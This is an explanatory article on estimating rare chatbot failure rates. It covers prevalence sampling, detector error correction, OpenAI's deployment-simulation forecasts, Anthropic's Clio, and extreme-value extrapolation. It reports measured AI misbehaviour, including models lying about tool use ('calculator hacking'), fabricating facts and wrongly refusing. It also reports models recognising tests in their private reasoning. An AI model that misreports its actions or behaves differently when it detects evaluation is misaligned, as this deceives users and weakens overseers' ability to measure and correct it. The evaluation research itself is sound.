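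Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the method often gives negative estimates and treats the test's error rates as known when they are also estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because r − f is then close to zero. Even with a strong grader, the correction is unstable when failures are rare. In the running example, r − f is 0.89, which is far from zero, and the instability comes entirely from the numerator.

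The correction fails completely when a detector flags nothing, because with m at zero the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

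The language model grading those conversations detected some of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke one of a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. A deployer should measure the recall of the whole pipeline, because testing the grader alone would have missed this fault.

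The correction is more useful when failures are at least as common as false alarms, or when a deployer can measure the error rates once and reuse them for months. Reusing them after a model update is risky because the new model's writing style may trigger more false alarms. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

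### Reviewing what the detector did not flag

Reviewing only flagged replies gives the detector's precision but not its recall, so it can't give a failure rate. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their results. A deployer can estimate the rate by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged replies. In this method, called stratified sampling, the deployer divides the replies into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and scales each result up to the size of its group.

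Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of 10 million turns. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged replies and find 300 failures, which implies about 3,000 failures among all the flagged turns. They also read 10,000 unflagged replies and find none. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged replies could still be failures, and since there are 9.99 million of them, the detector could have missed about 3,000. The total is therefore somewhere between roughly 3,000 and 6,000, or 3 to 6 in 10,000 turns. (Chance variation in the flagged group adds about 300 either way.)

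If the reviewers in this example had read 11,000 replies chosen at random instead of a stratified sample, and found 3 failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate would have run from about 0.6 to 8 in 10,000. Stratifying gives a much narrower interval for the same amount of reading, and it gives the reviewers 300 real failures to study instead of 3.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. A single failure among the 10,000 unflagged replies reviewed would represent about 1,000 missed ones. To reduce the possible number of missed failures from 3,000 to 300, reviewers would have to read 100,000 unflagged replies without finding a failure. Reading unflagged replies is dull, and a deployer may be tempted to skip it, but the upper limit on the failure rate is unknown without it.

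Pinterest varies the chance of selection gradually instead of dividing posts into flagged and unflagged. Each post's chance rises with its views and with a risk score from the company's existing safety models. A post that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as another then counts for a fiftieth as much in the estimate, so oversampling risky posts doesn't inflate the rate. Every post has some chance of selection, even if its risk score is low.

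Over a year of daily use, this method made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as in one chosen by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, as much as labelling about 3.4 times as many posts would have. But the setting that relied most heavily on the risk score made the interval almost three times as wide as the moderate setting did, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

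### How Meta and YouTube measure prevalence

Social media companies have published rates of this kind for years, calling them "prevalence". Facebook (2021) explained why it preferred prevalence to the figure it had once emphasised, the share of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before anyone reported it. That share had passed 97%, but it was calculated only from posts Facebook had removed, so it didn't measure how much hate speech people were still seeing.

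Meta defines prevalence as the share of all views that went to violating content. It samples views from Facebook and Instagram, and reviewers label their content. For some kinds of violation, it samples more heavily in contexts where violations are more likely. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar measure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, which is the share of video views that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules. Reviewers label a sample of views each quarter.

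Both companies count views, so a violating post counts more when more people see it. Meta publishes separate rates for different violations. It reported that 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 were of nudity or sexual activity, and 0.20% to 0.21% were of violent or graphic content. YouTube's headline figure combines violations of all its rules except the one on spam, so it could stay the same while one kind of violation doubled and another shrank.

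Changes in labelling can move these figures as much as changes in what people see. Meta's rate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the Violative View Rate in 2025.

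The companies also assess their own performance. When YouTube introduced its measure in 2021, the NZ Herald pointed out that the rate could fall simply because YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations, and that nobody independent had audited the data. Google then commissioned an expert at the consultancy Analysis Group to review the sampling. That review is useful, but it doesn't show whether YouTube's reviewers judged the videos correctly.

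A chatbot deployer could publish the same kind of figure by counting each turn as one view. Measuring it would cost more, because one label on a popular video covers millions of views, while one label on a chatbot's reply usually covers only one.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
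|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures count users in distress, not bad replies, so they would be the same even if ChatGPT had answered every message perfectly. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at around this time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. It would be a serious misreading to report that ChatGPT had failed 1.2 million suicidal people a week.

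The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one kind of distress, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that small differences in method can have a large effect when the events are so rare. In a footnote, it says it must accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't report its detector's precision or recall, or say whether it corrected the estimates for false alarms. If it didn't, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% would account for half of the messages in the psychosis row.

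OpenAI reported the quality of replies only in relative terms. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. Without the starting rates, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many bad replies remained. The absolute scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) don't supply those rates, because they come from a test of challenging prompts, not from production traffic. On that test, the new model passed 92.6% of the mental health prompts and the old one passed 27.3%.

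To measure the chance that a suicidal user gets a dangerous reply, a deployer would have to find the distressed conversations first and then grade the replies within them. Dividing one published rate by another doesn't give this chance. Williams and colleagues later measured 3.7 replies per 100,000 turns with unsafe help on self-harm or suicide for GPT-5.4, and dividing that by OpenAI's 50 messages per 100,000 with suicidal signs gives about 7%. But the two rates come from different models, months and definitions, and some of the unsafe replies may have gone to people whose messages showed no sign of distress.

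### Protecting the people in the logs

The conversations that matter most for safety are often the ones people would least like a stranger to read. Removing names and addresses doesn't fully protect their privacy, because a detailed account of someone's illness or divorce can still identify them.

Researchers can have a language model read private conversations and let people read only public ones. Eloundou and colleagues developed and checked their method on public datasets, then ran it on private ChatGPT conversations and looked only at the totals and short descriptions it produced. Akpinar and colleagues recommend a similar approach and suggest avoiding routine human review of real users' conversations.

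The weakness of this approach is that a detector's error rates on public conversations may not hold for private ones. Dobi and colleagues insist on checking their labels against a random sample of the same Pinterest posts that the estimate covers, since error rates from a convenient test set could be misleading. Chatbot conversations can be much more private than Pinterest posts, so a company that follows this advice for its chatbot has to let somebody read some very personal messages. Public conversations are a poor substitute in other ways too. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared online, the proportion with a toxic reply ranged from 3.0% to 5.8% depending on the detector.

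Anthropic's Clio is a system for finding patterns in conversations without people reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
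4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on about 19,500 artificial conversations whose topics were known. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but the privacy protection may be weaker than this result suggests. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

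A deployer can use Clio to find where its safety classifiers make mistakes. The researchers had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where those scores and Anthropic's classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content. Findings like these can help a deployer decide which unflagged conversations to review.

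When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has used Clio this way to find networks of automated accounts whose individual conversations looked innocent.

Clio is badly suited to estimating the rate of a rare failure. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. A failure that occurred in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, so a minimum of 50 would remove it even if the clustering were perfect.

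### How long it takes to notice a change

After release, a deployer also wants to know if its chatbot gets worse. Suppose graders label 20,000 random turns a day, and the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Graders would then find an average of two failures every five days instead of one. To detect the change with the usual targets of 5% significance and 80% power, the deployer needs about 2.35 million labelled turns from before it and as many from after it. At 20,000 a day, labelling the turns from after the change takes about four months.

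Even if the deployer knew the old rate almost exactly from years of labels, it would need about two months. A chatbot with a billion turns a week would produce an extra 10,000 failures each week, or about 170,000 over four months.

Larger changes are much easier to notice. A tenfold rise would take about five days to confirm. If the rate rose a hundredfold, the first day's sample would contain about 20 failures, too many to attribute to chance.

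Running the detector on all traffic gives a faster but more ambiguous warning. Suppose it has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a billion turns, it flags about 9,000 real failures and a million harmless replies. If the failure rate doubles, the number of flags rises by 9,000, or 0.9%. Chance would typically move the total by only about 1,000, so the rise is clear within a week. But the total would rise by about the same amount if the false-alarm rate went from 0.1% to 0.101%, perhaps because a popular new television series prompted users to ask about murders.

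The deployer then needs to tell whether the chatbot has got worse or the detector is making mistakes. Pinterest alerts a member of staff when a weekly figure moves by more than its normal noise. It treats sudden rises as suspect, because false alarms raise a rare rate far more than missed violations lower it. Staff relabel the same posts and send those that most affect the estimate to experts. If the labels are wrong, staff correct the figures for the affected days.

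Dobi and colleagues found that many daily movements came more from labelling errors and changes in topic than from sampling noise. Collecting more labels doesn't fix either labelling errors or changes in topic. Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, but only because its violations are far more common than 1 in 100,000.

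## Predicting failure rates before a model is released

A deployer can find failures in its logs only after users have encountered them, so it has to test a new model some other way before release. It can use prompts that made earlier models fail, or replay ordinary conversations that users had with the current model and see what the new one writes instead.

### What difficult prompts can measure

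OpenAI builds its challenging-prompt tests from real conversations in which its existing models gave poor replies. It publishes the scores in system cards, its safety reports on new models. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic," and repeats the warning in its September card for GPT-6 Astra.

Difficult prompts reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models, because both fail often enough to show a difference. On the hate prompts, GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 5.7%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates, a deployer needs about 450 prompts per model to detect a difference that large. In production traffic, the rate of hateful replies rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns between the same two models, and detecting that rise takes about 99,000 labelled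 turns per model.

But the scores are a poor guide to which failures users will meet most often. The table uses figures for GPT-5.4 from Williams and colleagues.

| Kind of failure | Challenging prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 production turns | Test rate ÷ production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 146 |
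| Disallowed sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |

GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on the prompts about graphic violence as on the prompts about sexual content, but in production, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common.

A test score leaves out how often users send prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose a share s of production turns resemble the test prompts, and the model fails in a fraction f of those turns and a fraction g of all the others. Its production failure rate is then

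s·f + (1 − s)·g.

The test estimates only f. A deployer could try to learn the rest from experience, by checking how past scores related to past production rates. Williams and colleagues did this for each kind of failure with the equation

log q = α·log x + β,

where x is the share of challenging prompts that a model failed and q is its production failure rate. They chose α and β to fit three earlier models, then put in GPT-5.4's test score. For harassment, this gave 47.6 per 100,000, which is reasonably close to the true rate of 63.4. For help with non-violent crimes, it gave 0.7, and the true rate was 11.4. Three models are very few for fitting two unknowns, so large misses are not surprising.

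### What a near-perfect score means

The estimate for non-violent crimes was so low because GPT-5.4's failure rate on prompts in that category was 0.0%, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In production, the rate only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns. A billion turns would still contain 114,000 such failures.

The confidence interval around a test result covers only the sampling error among test prompts. It doesn't cover uncertainty about the share of similar requests in real traffic, which can matter far more. Suppose a system card reports that a model replied harmlessly to 99.8% of harmful requests, give or take 0.1 percentage points. If 1 in 1,000 production turns resembles those test requests, a billion turns contain a million of them, and the model fails on about 2,000, with an interval of 1,000 to 3,000. If 1 in 100 turns resembles them, the model fails on about 20,000.

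The same calculation applies to over-refusal. If 1 in 50 turns resembles the sensitive but harmless requests in the tests, the model would wrongly refuse about 80,000 times in a billion turns. Users would meet 40 wrongful refusals for every harmful reply, even though the model's error rate on the tests was only twice as high for over-refusal (0.4%) as for harmful replies (0.2%).

### Replaying real conversations

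Deployment simulation avoids having to guess the mix of requests, because it starts from a random sample of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to seven steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Throw away the current model's reply and everything after it.
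3. Have the new model write a reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
4. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
5. Have a grader label every reply for each kind of failure on the list, including any that the audit has added.
6. Freeze the resulting rates as forecasts, along with the grader's instructions.
7. After release, run the same grader on the new model's production traffic and compare the rates.

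Suppose the new model writes 50 hateful replies in 200,000 replayed conversations. The forecast is 25 per 100,000 turns, but because of sampling error, the true rate for such conversations could be anywhere between about 19 and 33. With 10 hateful replies, the forecast is 5 per 100,000 and the range is roughly 2 to 9. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods.

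The best reason to record a forecast before release and leave it unchanged is that production traffic can show it to be wrong. Challenging-prompt scores can't be tested this way because they aren't predictions about production traffic. Comparing the forecast with the measured rate doesn't test the grader, though. If the grader misses half of all hateful replies, it halves both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two still agree.

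Like any test on stored conversations, the method checks only the model's next reply, not how the user would react to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the failure rates of each of the last three models by replaying conversations from its predecessor. They did this in hindsight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but for GPT-5.4 they made forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the outcomes. Eleven categories were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine mostly covered ways of misleading users, such as inventing search results.

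Among the categories that both methods covered, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

This gap slightly overstates simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. A deployer probably cares much more about the large changes, and simulation seems better at predicting those, but there are only a few cases to judge from.

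Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Across the three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only the previous model's rates would probably get a high correlation too.

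Reusing the previous model's failure rates as the prediction is a serious alternative to simulation because it takes no extra work. The table compares the two methods for some of GPT-5.4's failures, with all rates per 100,000 turns.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
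| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did very well at predicting the rate of lying about tools, which more than tripled. It did badly on harassment and fabricated facts, for which the old rates were much closer to the actual rates than the simulated ones were. It also forecast a small fall in emotional reliance, but the rate went up two and a half times.

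The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The forecasts for disallowed content also tended to be too low, which is the worse kind of error in a safety test. Eight of the 11 were underestimates, and together they added up to about 222 failures per 100,000 turns, compared with 312 in production.

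### Did simulation beat doing nothing?

Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers publicly registered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They found no detectable advantage. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two-thirds of the time.

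The scoring rule explains part of this. For a forecast p, a sample of N turns and K failures, it assigns the penalty

−(K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)),

divided by N. The penalty is larger when the forecast made the observed number of failures more surprising. Under this rule, a large miss on a common failure costs far more than the same proportional miss on a rare one. Fabricated facts alone had more influence on the result than all 11 kinds of disallowed content combined. On disallowed content, the two methods' total penalties were almost identical. So the poor overall result came mostly from other kinds of misbehaviour, but for offensive and unsafe content simulation still had no clear advantage over copying the old rates.

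Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours using the old rates as predictions. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories. This comparison favours simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor. A deployer also can't know before release which categories those will be. Still, simulation can sometimes reveal a new problem before release, which reusing the old rates can never do.

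Simulation did better against the challenging prompts, once the researchers had converted those scores into rates. It was closer in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047. But this isn't a clean confirmation, because the researchers changed the analysis along the way:

- They registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out.
- After its release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.
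- Once they had seen the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made simulation look better than it was.

Before the researchers corrected the mistakes, the April forecasts gave p = 0.006 in the comparison with challenging prompts and p = 0.20 in the comparison with the old rates. The researchers deserve credit for publishing corrections that weakened their case. They write that the final result against challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory.

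### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the deployer collected the old ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. If the replay environment were perfect, this "self-replay" would give the same failure rate as production, apart from chance. The total error then splits into two factors:

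forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ actual).

The first factor reflects the change in conversations, since both rates come from the same model in the same replay environment. The second reflects the environment, since both rates come from the same model and the same mix of conversations. The two errors can partly cancel. If self-replay gives half the actual rate and the forecast is 1.2 times the self-replay rate, the forecast is 0.6 times the actual rate.

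Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from that used to serve real users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because, if a reply depends on a web search, the replay may get different results from the ones the user would have got.

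OpenAI treats this as good news, since engineers can improve a replay environment but can't control what users will ask. That seems right, though a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.5 could still miss a doubling of the failure rate. The three forecasts also covered successive models in the same product, and a release that adds major new features could change people's conversations much more than GPT-5.4 did.

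Conversations change even without a new model. In the median category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during those weeks. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period, and they now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

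### Finding failures nobody had listed

Grading can only count failures that someone has already defined, so the procedure also includes an audit. The audit's one success so far is finding calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. The audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before users did. However, the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and a single case is weak evidence that the audit would find other failures.

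For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. The audit of production traffic found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 turns, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a failure that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

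### Whether a model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users. To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave whole transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

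The copy of GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, people were trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' private reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor the reply. They found it in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% from tests for cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

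These results support replaying real conversations, but they are weaker evidence against tests for offensive replies. The six groups covered scheming, cheating, coding, mathematics and research questions, and none was a set of challenging prompts about hate or self-harm. OpenAI takes many of its safety prompts from real traffic, and it says those prompts don't have this problem.

Newer models may also become better at recognising replay. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The replayed agents used simulated tools, which are harder to make realistic than a chat, and the original traffic came from a mixture of models. Even so, the agreement between real and simulated traffic for GPT-5.2 may not hold for later models. Mowshowitz (2026),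 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

### A version for outsiders

Only the deployer has the conversations that the method needs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could replay WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's production traffic.

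Forecasts from WildChat worked better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one.

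Some errors were much larger than the average. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, in either direction. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most connected with using tools or doing long tasks than for the rest. WildChat contains little of that kind of use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty also became about three times worse without access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

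A WildChat replay is therefore good enough to tell an outside researcher roughly which failures are common in ordinary chat. It isn't good enough to check a company's claim that its offence rate has fallen by a third. It is also unclear how well the method works for other companies' chatbots, because only OpenAI has compared WildChat forecasts with its own production traffic. (WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models in the first place, which may give those models an advantage.)

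Researchers can use public conversations to give competing models the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to classify each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

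Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or whether both methods are picking up everyday faults, such as making things up or refusing badly. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### What OpenAI has published since

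OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for the chatbot as well as scores on challenging prompts. The company replayed ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.5 using GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of the new model, and estimated that Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. It expected roughly the same amount of disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. The two statistically significant changes were a predicted rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a predicted fall in bad replies about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

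Under the forecast, failures involving sexual content would rise from about 500,000 to 700,000 per billion turns. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar. People can dispute whether such a rate is tolerable, but a score on challenging prompts would not have given them these numbers.

Either change could still be a false alarm, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories. It also warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare failures.

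The gap between the 8.6 harassing replies and GPT-5.4's 63.4 is not good evidence that harassment fell by a factor of seven, because 8.6 is a forecast and 63.4 is a production measurement. OpenAI also changed its simulation pipeline significantly between the two. As with challenging-prompt scores, it is safer to compare models within one card, and in July OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way.

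The newer pipeline seems more realistic. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the median failure rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one. This test measures only errors from the replay environment, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts for GPT-5.6 would be if users' conversations changed. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it couldn't check them fairly against production because the pipeline had changed. It promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

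In September, OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6 Astra included challenging prompts but no forecast for ordinary chat. OpenAI used deployment simulation only for coding work inside the company, where GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also have a section on challenging prompts but no chat forecast. The GPT-5.6 card had included both. It is unclear whether OpenAI resumed the chat forecasts with GPT-6.2 in November.

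## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI's replay experiments could measure failure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. A chatbot with a billion turns a week would still produce 5,000 failures a week at that rate, and some failures are serious enough to matter at a thousandth of that rate. To estimate lower rates, researchers measure how likely a reply was to fail instead of only recording whether it did.

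### The risk in a single prompt

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply from the model shows a given behaviour. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic. Two prompts might both get harmless replies in a test, even though one gets a harmful reply 1 time in 50 and the other 1 time in 50 million.

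Many prompts that look safe have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. When they took one reply to each request, built from the model's most likely next words, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, the same model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

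Researchers can measure an elicitation probability by asking the same question many times, but measuring a probability of 1 in a million this way takes millions of replies. If they can specify the exact text they are worried about, they can calculate its probability without the model ever writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a particular reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. However, this calculation covers only one wording, and most harmful replies could be worded in thousands of ways.

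Averaging the elicitation probabilities of all the prompts in production traffic gives the failure rate per turn. But the same average can come from very different sets of prompts, so Jones and colleagues also forecast two other quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

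1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million. The worst-query risk is also 1 in a million, but the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The aggregate risk would be the same if one prompt failed 63% of the time and the others never did. The deployer could then look for that prompt and fix the model's response to it, which wouldn't work when every prompt is equally unlikely to cause a failure.

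### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a test

The more prompts a deployer tries, the higher the worst elicitation probability is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises regularly enough to forecast. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of about −2.6, 1 in 1,000 has −1.9, and 50% has 0.4.

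The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of prompts scoring above s shrinks exponentially as s rises. If 1 prompt in n scores above s(n), then for large n

s(n) = a + b·log n,

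which is a straight line when plotted against log n. The researchers assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern. They give some reasons to expect this, but it is a hypothesis to test and not a theorem about chatbots.

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score represents the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth-highest represents the worst in 100. If these scores are −1.5 and −2.0, the highest score rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The formula p = e^(−e^(−s)) turns each score back into a probability.

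| Number of prompts | Worst score | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

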